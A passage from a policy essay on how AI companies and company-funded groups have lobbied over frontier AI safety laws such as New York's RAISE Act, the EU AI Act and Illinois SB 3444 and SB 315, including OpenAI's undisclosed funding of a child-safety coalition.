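Accounts differ on the deadline for reporting incidents. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that Hochul had lengthened it. But IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* and a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, give 72 hours for the final law. Hochul's opening proposal copied California's 15-day limit, which may explain the discrepancy. According to Berman and Oberfield, the 72 hours start when the developer determines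 that an incident has occurred. A company that notices something strange on 1 March and concludes on 20 March that it was a critical incident would have until 23 March to report it.

Another change, which could matter in court, lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that SB 53 doesn't spell this out.

RAISE also lost a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature passed this clause and that it was dropped in negotiations that industry heavily influenced. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also attributes the loss to industry opposition, but says the clause was in the bill's original version. If the clause was removed before June, legislators removed it, not Hochul.

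Industry groups asked for a weaker RAISE Act. The AI Alliance called the bill "unworkable" in June and paid for advertisements against it in November. More than 150 parents asked Governor Hochul to sign it unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the revenue threshold and lower fines with California's SB 53, their obvious source. But City & State reports that SB 53 had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. If so, when Hochul decided to copy its text, companies got much of what they had already won in California.

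### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. Systems for hiring or medical devices, for instance, counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. The draft had no special requirements for general-purpose models, but during 2022 EU lawmakers considered extending the high-risk requirements to them.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. That month the European Parliament adopted a text with a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models". This moved in the direction OpenAI had requested, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the burden on the companies that use a model. There is a reasonable case for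 doing so, since a developer can't foresee every use.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating general-purpose models only through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had pressed their governments for this. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Mistral's ties to President Macron almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing. It also cites a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament in 2023. Meta sent a 134-page document of suggested rewrites.

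The three governments mostly lost. The final act requires developers to document general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act's rules for general-purpose models are stricter than those in the 2021 draft and milder than some proposed in 2022. Lobbying can therefore appear to have gutted the act or to have failed, depending on which draft is used for comparison.

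Delaying a law's duties can also weaken it, even if the duties themselves change little. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed a package, the "digital omnibus", that included delays. CSIS's *Trump’s Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays* describes the package as part of a broader effort to simplify regulation. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

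The first group of those duties would have started six days later, on 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed that group by 16 months and the second by 12. The Commission's own reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Companies help write those standards, but so do many others, and late standards would have been a problem even if nobody had written a letter. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, so it didn't only weaken the law.

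### Liability shields and OpenAI in Illinois

Comparing drafts doesn't help much when a company helped to shape the first one. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026, and described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises its terms. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met two conditions:

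- It didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, would also satisfy the publication duty.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Recklessness generally means ignoring a risk one knows about, while negligence means failing to take reasonable care. If an engineer forgets to switch on the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and a user then kills 150 people, the engineer's mistake is probably negligence. The families could normally sue the developer, but under SB 3444 they would lose as long as the documents were online. If the same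 mistake had injured 99 people and done little property damage, the bill wouldn't shield the developer.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

One reasonable argument for limiting liability is that a single accident could bankrupt a company whose product benefits millions of people, and fear of that could keep the product off the market. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957 for this reason. But those companies have to carry insurance and pay into a pool for victims, whereas SB 3444 mostly required AI developers to publish documents. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported in 2025, didn't pass, but it would at least have required developers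 to be certified by a private body before they gained a defence against some injury lawsuits.

In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill with a liability shield, saying that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the shield. It said it had testified for the bill because the bill contributed to national standards, and that it had been "silent" on the shield.

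That explanation is weak. The shield was the main thing the bill offered developers, and a company that testifies for a bill can easily name a clause it dislikes. OpenAI may still have changed its mind. After public outrage at SB 3444, it joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a stronger bill that safety groups supported. Transformer thinks this was the first time OpenAI had backed third-party audits in a state bill.

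SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). It resembles the California and New York laws but adds the yearly outside audit that both states had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the maximum fines match New York's and that the audits start in 2028. The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had argued that an audit duty was premature because nobody had certified auditors or agreed on standards, an objection that the late start date partly addresses.

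The audit checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, which may be vague. An auditor can't find a violation of a statement like "may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center quotes from one company.

Companies have used similar drafting tactics on rules for consumer products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state chatbot bills to exempt some of their key products. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a California ballot measure on chatbot safety that appeared designed to compete with a stricter one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*.

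### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption could remove fifty state bills at once, which would be faster than softening them one at a time. The House passed the first attempt, the ten-year moratorium, in May 2025, but the Senate removed it. An effort to attach preemption to that year's defence bill also failed, and Trump then turned to his executive order.

The order was milder than a leaked draft. It no longer criticised SB 53 by name, and Trump promised not to seek preemption of lawful state rules on child safety. Transformer argued that AI companies hadn't lobbied for the order and didn't want it, because years of court cases would leave them less certain about the rules. Most large companies did want Congress to preempt state laws, so they may have objected more to the use of an order than to preemption itself.

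Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. In Colorado, however, Governor Jared Polis signed a scaled-back replacement for the state's AI law in May 2026, after federal litigation (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The lawsuit may have contributed, but Polis had already expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

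Safety advocates disagreed about whether to bargain over federal preemption of state AI laws. In late 2025 the writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged them to consider a deal, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued against it. Supporters of a deal argued that Congress might preempt state laws anyway and offer nothing in return, while opponents argued that Congress had little to offer yet.

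Waiting improved the advocates' position. By May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. When SB 315 passed that month, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that the offer was no longer good enough, because a state had already gone further. The three main federal proposals of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, which supports that analysis, though the Hugging Face hack and the midterm elections may also have influenced Congress.

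### Where the companies stood

The table shows the public positions of four large developers. A dash means that the company took no clear public position of its own.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Lobbied for lighter duties; signed the code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code | Lobbied for lighter duties; signed the code | Lobbied for lighter duties; refused to sign |
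| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | "Support if amended", then cautiously favourable without endorsing it | Opposed unless amended | Registered "concerns" |
| SB 53 (2025) | Opposed; asked for a stronger version in 2026 | Endorsed | – | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Says it worked with legislators on it | Its policy chief criticised the bill before Hochul's changes | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
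| Preemption, as of September 2025 | For | Against | For, with a light federal framework | For |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Supported, then disowned the shield | Opposed | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. Anthropic's has been steadier, but it still asked for a much less strict version of SB 1047 before speaking well of the bill. The two companies disagreed again over a 2026 Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

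The entries for trade groups are less certain than the others. CCIA represents Google and Meta, but a trade group can oppose a bill that some of its members don't mind. Members can also leave it to the group to state unpopular positions. Investors can likewise act through groups they fund. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 315, while the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, which the firm also funds, expressed support after the bill had passed.

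### A patchwork of state laws

Three arguments come up in almost all of these fights. The first is that different state rules are costly, and it is strongest when the rules contradict each other. If one state made a developer publish a test result that another made it keep secret, the developer could not obey both. Even compatible rules mean more lawyers and more forms. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) warns that the remaining differences between the two laws could affect companies trying to comply.

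For frontier safety, though, state laws differ mostly in how strict they are. A developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours of first noticing it will usually also meet California's 15-day limit. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have mostly the same structure, and lawmakers there estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. The argument is stronger for rules on hiring or chatbots, where states have copied each other less.

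Rules can also be uniform at any level of strictness. New York cut its fines by 90% while bringing its law into line with California's, but California could have matched New York instead. A company that only wanted one rule would accept Congress copying Illinois's law. If it accepts only the weakest state's rule, it is arguing for weaker rules and should have to defend them on their merits.

### The burden on start-ups

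The best version of the argument that regulation hurts start-ups is about uncertainty as well as fixed costs. Anthropic's July 2024 letter reported a reasonable worry that a new agency with a vague mandate could end up harming start-ups and independent developers, even if that was not the bill's intent. A start-up can't easily budget for a rule that nobody has written yet. Small firms also build on large developers' models, so a duty on those developers may mean that small firms pay higher prices or wait longer for products.

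Legislators have answered most of this by exempting small companies. SB 1047's $100 million threshold left out nearly all start-ups, and Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the bill would largely exempt smaller players. The later laws do the same with a $500 million revenue threshold.

The exemption also leaves a gap, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. In May 2026 a new company called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to build AI that improves itself. Such a company could train a very capable model before it sells anything, and so avoid the main duties under the California and New York laws. New York's original test, which was based on computing power, was better suited to covering it.

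### The race with China

The last argument is that safety laws would make America lose its lead over China. The best version of this argument is that AI could decide which country has the stronger economy and military, Chinese developers are close behind, and American law doesn't bind them. A rule that delayed American models by six months might then put a less careful developer in front, so someone who cared only about safety could oppose it.

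This argument is about delay, so it applies to some clauses much more than others. SB 1047's pre-release duties, or New York's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, could have slowed a developer down. It is hard to see how a requirement to publish a safety plan or report accidents would do so, yet preemption would remove those lighter rules too.

The people making this argument also apply it inconsistently, which makes it less convincing. In the same week that Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws to keep America ahead, he allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Chinese developers were short of such chips, so the sales could help them much more than a Californian disclosure rule would. Anthropic, by contrast, wants America to stay ahead and supports both chip controls and transparency laws.

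The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives a fuller reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that countries which give up safety rules for the sake of the race don't get what they were promised:

- The lead doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Deregulation doesn't reliably speed up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.
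- Weaker oversight makes a country less secure, since it makes dangerous capabilities easier for adversaries and terrorists to get.

The first point can also support the opposite conclusion. If the lead is only a few months, even a short delay could lose it, and a few months might matter a great deal if AI systems are speeding up AI research. The second point holds for only some rules, so it can't settle a dispute about a particular bill. Abiri's third point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. If a careless American developer lets someone steal a model that can help build a biological weapon, Americans are in danger even if China is years behind.

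## Nonprofits founded or funded by AI companies

Nonprofits as well as companies make the arguments about patchworks, start-ups and China to legislators, and the companies founded or fund some of those nonprofits. Critics call an organisation a "front group" when it presents itself as independent but doesn't plainly disclose the interest that founded, funds or directs it.

### Why a company would want somebody else to speak

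Officials know that a company will object to a costly rule whether or not the rule is bad, so they discount its objections. Suppose an official thinks a bill is 50% likely to do more harm than good, and that an AI company would object 95% of the time if the bill were harmful and 90% of the time if it were not. The company's objection should raise the official's estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a children's charity with no stake in the matter would object 80% of the time if the bill were harmful and 20% of the time if it were not, its objection should raise the estimate to 80%.

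If the company instead pays the charity to object whatever the charity thinks, the objection carries no information, so the estimate should stay at 50%. But an official who doesn't know about the payment will still move to 80%, which gives the company a reason to hide it. A Monsanto executive reasoned the same way about outside advocates for the weedkiller Roundup, writing in an email that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

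### Corporate grants and comments to regulators

That email appears in *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), the best study of the practice, though it predates the current fights over AI. The study used American public records to match grants from large companies' charitable foundations, listed in tax filings, with the comments that organisations sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. The data cover 892 companies that commented at least once between 2003 and 2016, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and also commented.

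In a typical year, a given company and a given nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule, since most pairs have no interests in common. The chance was 76% higher if the company had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before. This test compares each pair only with itself in other years, which accounts for drug companies tending to fund health charities and both commenting on health rules. The increase was 46% in a stricter version that also accounted for years when either organisation was unusually active. In that version, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link.

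Bertrand and colleagues then measured how similar the comments were:

1. They combined everything an organisation had submitted on a rule in one year.
2. They gave each word a weight, which was high if the word appeared often in that comment but rarely in others.
3. They compressed the weights into a shorter list of numbers, so that words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage" and "borrower", count as related.
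4. They treated each list as an arrow and took the cosine of the angle between the company's arrow and the nonprofit's. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

An invented example skips the third step and uses only three words, "start-ups", "patchwork" and "children". Their weights are 4, 3 and 0 in a company's comment, 3, 4 and 0 in one nonprofit's, and 3, 0 and 4 in another's. Each comment's arrow has a length of 5, so the company's similarity to the first nonprofit is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and its similarity to the second is (4 × 3) ÷ 25, or 0.48.

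After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comment was closer in wording to its donor's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This effect is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would move a comment from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though a less demanding comparison gives a similar figure that easily meets it. Comments with similar wording can still disagree, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared how negative the comments were, and found no sign that grantees were using their donors' words to argue against them.

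The third result concerns the discussion of comments that an agency publishes when it finishes a rule. The wording of that discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment if one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the company was more than twice as likely to be mentioned if a recent grantee had commented. These figures barely changed after controlling for how much the company spent on lobbying the agency. However, they measure attention, and an agency can discuss a company's comment at length and still decide against the company.

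*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35% of what companies spent on federal lobbying. The estimate also implies that most corporate giving is not politically motivated, so a grant from an AI company is by itself weak evidence of a political motive.

### Whether the grants buy the comments

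One objection is that companies may simply fund groups that already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues consider this possibility, which they call "comments facilitation", where the grant only helps a like-minded group afford to write. They call the other interpretation, in which the grant changes what the nonprofit writes, "comments-for-sale".

The comparisons within each pair make the second interpretation harder to believe, because a company would have to give its money just when the nonprofit happened to agree with it. But large companies employ people in Washington to watch for those moments, so the statistics alone don't settle the question.

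Funding charities that already agree with a company can also mislead officials. Suppose five charities sincerely think a bill is harmful, five think it is fine, and none can afford to send a comment. A company gives grants to the five that oppose the bill. The agency then receives five objections and no comments in support, although the charities are evenly divided and none has changed its mind.

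Some individual cases look much more like a nonprofit selling its support. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as "unclear" after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million. In 2014 the Florida conference of the civil rights group NAACP sent regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of a power company that funded it. Its director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. Journalists, researchers and courts uncovered such cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

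The link between grants and comments was stronger for contentious rules and in industries where a few companies take most of the revenue. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. But the study covers only grants from corporate foundations, not direct gifts from companies and their executives, which are even harder to trace. It also covers only federal rules, while most of the fights over AI have been in state legislatures. The best-documented state case is a campaign about children and chatbots in California.

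### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. He objected that its restrictions were broad enough to ban children from using such products altogether. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the bill, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other large technology groups had opposed it.

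The next month Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, filed a ballot measure to put the lost protections to the voters. OpenAI filed its competing measure in December. This is an effective way to fight a popular proposal in California because, under the state constitution, if voters approve two measures at the same election, the one with more votes prevails wherever they conflict. If 55% voted for the strict measure and 58% for the mild one, the mild one would override the strict one on those points.

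Common Sense Media therefore had a good reason to bargain. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it was the author of the merged text. The act would have required companies to use technology that estimates or checks users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, given parents more control, and stopped chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with children. KQED reported that the act would also have required yearly independent audits and let the state's attorney general enforce it.

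Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee the day before the announcement, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarised on the blog of the privacy company Mysterium VPN. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act.

In February, emails asking child-safety groups for support described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". Several advocacy groups objected to the measure in an open letter. Common Sense Media met with opponents that month, and the sponsors then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The committee debuted publicly on 17 March as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. The Standard called the priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but neither its homepage nor its membership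 page mentioned the company.

The Standard published its findings on 1 April. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that organisers at several nonprofits said they had seen no indication that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed the coalition, and that at least two groups withdrew. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", without calling them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had learned of OpenAI's role earlier and declined to join.

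OpenAI's involvement was never completely secret. A local television report, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, said that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. But a viewer would have concluded from this that the coalition already existed and OpenAI had decided to support it. Wilkins calls the coalition a front group. The term fits its recruitment drive, because the people it asked for endorsements couldn't learn from its website who was paying for it. It fits the original ballot measure less well, since OpenAI had openly announced the measure with an established charity.

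### What the critics wanted instead

In mid-March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, joined other groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. The measure was only on hold, so OpenAI could in principle revive it if legislators wrote something the company disliked. The table draws on EPIC's (2026) account of the letter, the earlier open letter, and Golin's comments to the Standard.

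| Question | The merged measure | What critics wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take a company to court? | The attorney general; EPIC says the measure limited families' ability to sue | Families as well |
| Which harms does it cover? | Mainly emotional manipulation, simulated romance and advertising to children | A wider range |
| How would companies identify children? | Age-assurance technology | Stronger rules; the open letter said the measure would undermine age verification |
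| Who writes the rules? | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Lawmakers, with advocates, parents and public health professionals |

The first row probably mattered most to OpenAI. According to the letter, at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. A limit on lawsuits could be worth far more than $10 million to OpenAI, while age checks and parental controls cost it comparatively little. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* suggested another motive, since Altman also heads a company that provides age verification. That is a reason for suspicion, but Gizmodo gave no evidence that the measure would have brought that company any business.

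Steyer defended the compromise as "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). He was praising his own deal, but compromising was defensible because the governor had just vetoed the stricter bill, and the alternative was an expensive campaign against a company that could outspend a charity many times over. In return, Common Sense Media lent OpenAI its credibility, as its name was used in the February emails to vouch for the measure.

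OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition. In a later letter to Newsom about children and chatbots, OpenAI pointed to parental controls it already offered, including notifications to parents in high-risk situations. The best defence of the coalition is that groups could read the priorities it asked them to endorse. But by endorsing them, the groups also lent their reputations to the organiser without knowing who it was.

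A separate statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. It says that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and asks people to judge the company's policy views by what it says and does publicly. The statement is mainly about Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman supports with his own money. But the coalition ran on OpenAI's money, and people could not easily attribute the advocacy in its emails to the company.

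The dispute ended when the legislature passed a chatbot law known as Adam's Law in August 2026. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. So the critics got a form of liability after the ballot measure stalled, along with age checks, parental controls and audits similar to those in the measure.

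### Degrees of disclosure in New York

Most company-backed groups are more open than the coalition was. In the campaign against New York's RAISE Act, the most open were trade groups such as CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which signed a joint letter under their own names. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces the letter. Chamber of Progress takes money from technology companies and publishes a list of its corporate partners. A legislator who receives its letter can quickly find out whose interests the group represents, and can still decide that the argument is good.

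IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with about 50 founding members, including Cornell, Yale and New York University. In its letter against the bill, the AI Alliance (2025) described its side as "representatives of the open source AI community", including academic experts and nonprofits as well as companies. That description is accurate, and the membership is public. But a reader may assume that the universities had studied the bill and opposed it, even though a university can join an alliance for its research projects without having a position on a state law.

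The AI Alliance's argument deserves an answer regardless of who funds the group. It objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they can't control, and would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so its developer can't later withdraw it or add a safeguard. Academic researchers depend on these models and have their own reasons to worry about losing them. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, had a commercial reason to make the same argument.

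The alliance's advertisements reached many more people than its letter. Field found that the alliance had probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on them in about a month, and that they may have reached more than two million people. People scrolling past an advertisement won't look up a membership list, so disclosure that is good enough for a legislator may be useless to them.

The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, campaigned as a voice for small companies. It spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from June to early August 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of the advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* predicted that the RAISE Act would eventually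 cover every start-up. Start-ups have their own interests in the law, and their investors share many of them, so the network's name isn't false, but it doesn't reveal that a venture capital firm with billions of dollars is one of the backers.

| Group | Who is behind it | What its audience could easily learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies | The companies' names, from a published list |
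| AI Alliance | Companies, universities and nonprofits | The members' names, but not which of them supported the campaign |
| American Innovators Network | Start-up investors and start-ups | That it speaks for innovators; the investors' role takes more searching |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI alone | Nothing about OpenAI from its homepage or membership page |

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

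OpenAI has itself argued that the public should know who funds advocacy groups. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. During the lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI suspected that wealthy competitors were behind the groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, and its attorney Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

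The suspicion had some basis, since Musk owns a competing AI company and Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit opposing the restructuring. If Musk had secretly paid for that brief, the judge would have wanted to know, for the same reason an agency would want to know about a corporate grant.

But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for much more than the names of funders. By his account, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, which OpenAI opposed. Messages to a legislator about SB 53 would reveal a good deal about a political opponent's strategy but very little about whether Musk was funding the campaign.

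Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life", according to *The Influence Machine*. Jay Edelson, who has reason to assume the worst because he represents a family suing OpenAI, said the company wanted to make litigation "hell" for its critics. OpenAI described the subpoenas as "a routine step in litigation" and said its legal team handled them, not Chris Lehane, who runs its political work. The subpoenas could have been both routine and stressful, since a routine demand from a large company can take up weeks of a small group's time.

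Encode answered that Musk had no part in the organisation, and it didn't hand over the messages. SB 53 became law that September despite the subpoenas. Less than four months later, OpenAI's lawyers formed the committee behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

A law could require advocacy groups to name their largest funders on their websites and in their emails. OpenAI would then have known who funded Encode, and the child-safety groups would have known who funded the coalition, without anyone's private messages being exposed. The main objection is that donors to unpopular causes may need privacy. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list, because members whose names became public had faced violence and lost their jobs. A rule that applied only to donors who provide more than, say, a tenth of a group's budget would leave nearly all individual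 members anonymous and still cover a coalition with one funder.

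## Whether ties to AI companies soften what safety nonprofits ask for

Some nonprofits that campaign for AI safety get money from people who have invested in AI companies, or employ people who used to work at those companies. These ties are much more open than OpenAI's role in the children's coalition was, and most are easy to confirm. It's harder to show that any of these groups would have asked for stricter laws without these ties.

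### Donors, shares, staff and access

Much of the money for AI safety has come from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant-maker has paid for research, fellowships and advocacy, and was a large early donor to the Center for AI Safety. In 2017 it also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the grant-maker's co-founders, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

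Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who led the company's first large funding round. Owning shares gives a donor a reason to dislike laws that would lower their value, even if the donor plans to give the money away. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. A law that cut the share price by 10% would cost the donor's grantees $5 million a year. The incentive is real but probably weak for people who fear a catastrophe.

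Staff move between AI companies and safety nonprofits in both directions. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, now runs a nonprofit institute that calls for outside safety audits. He told Fortune (2026) that independent laboratories test the batteries in a vacuum cleaner, whereas the public has to trust what AI companies report about their own tests.

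Nonprofits that test AI models also need access to them. METR has received free model access and computing credits from developers, though it says it doesn't take payment for its evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this support.

| Tie | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and also groups that want to regulate it | Grantees avoid demands that would upset the donor's friends |
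| Shares | Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic | Donors prefer rules that Anthropic can live with |
| Staff | Former OpenAI employees lead METR and Brundage's institute | They trust their old colleagues too much |
| Access | METR depends on developers' cooperation | It softens criticism to keep that cooperation |

All four inferences are plausible, but critics have mostly supported them by pointing to the ties themselves. Evidence for them would have to be something like a funder's email asking a group to drop a demand.

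### Research instead of campaigns

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied for binding safety laws until it ran short of money in 2025. He complained that funders favoured research and mild proposals over campaigns for such laws. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed.

He argued that the main problem is already well understood. A chief executive who releases an undertested model gets much of the profit, while the public bears most of the risk. A law could change that incentive, but another paper on the subject wouldn't. His modest minimum demand was that a developer be required to consult at least one other party, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

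The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* said that industry "should absolutely have a seat at the table", but accused large technology companies of trying to block every mandatory safeguard.

Green-Lowe had an interest in the argument because his own group needed the money. The ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher, since an analyst who spends a year drafting a bill could be counted either way. And funders had other reasons to prefer research. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, and some funders didn't know which laws would help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was little agreement about which ones would. Two years later he published a tentative list of policies, which included requiring a licence to develop frontier models. A funder that mainly wanted to spare AI companies from regulation would be unlikely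 to suggest that.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network drew lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that the licences it favoured would protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

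Politico documented who paid the fellows, but the claim that the arrangement served the leading companies was an inference, and it depends on the charge that those companies want strict rules. The inference also conflicts with Green-Lowe's complaint. If Open Philanthropy's money mainly produced pressure for licences, it can't also have mainly produced research and mild proposals. Congress hasn't passed a licensing law since, so the fellows either weren't pushing very hard for one or weren't very effective.

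It is still fair to object to outside groups paying the people who advise legislators, whatever the advice. But that objection applies beyond AI, including to the scientific societies that have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s.

### Ties to the left

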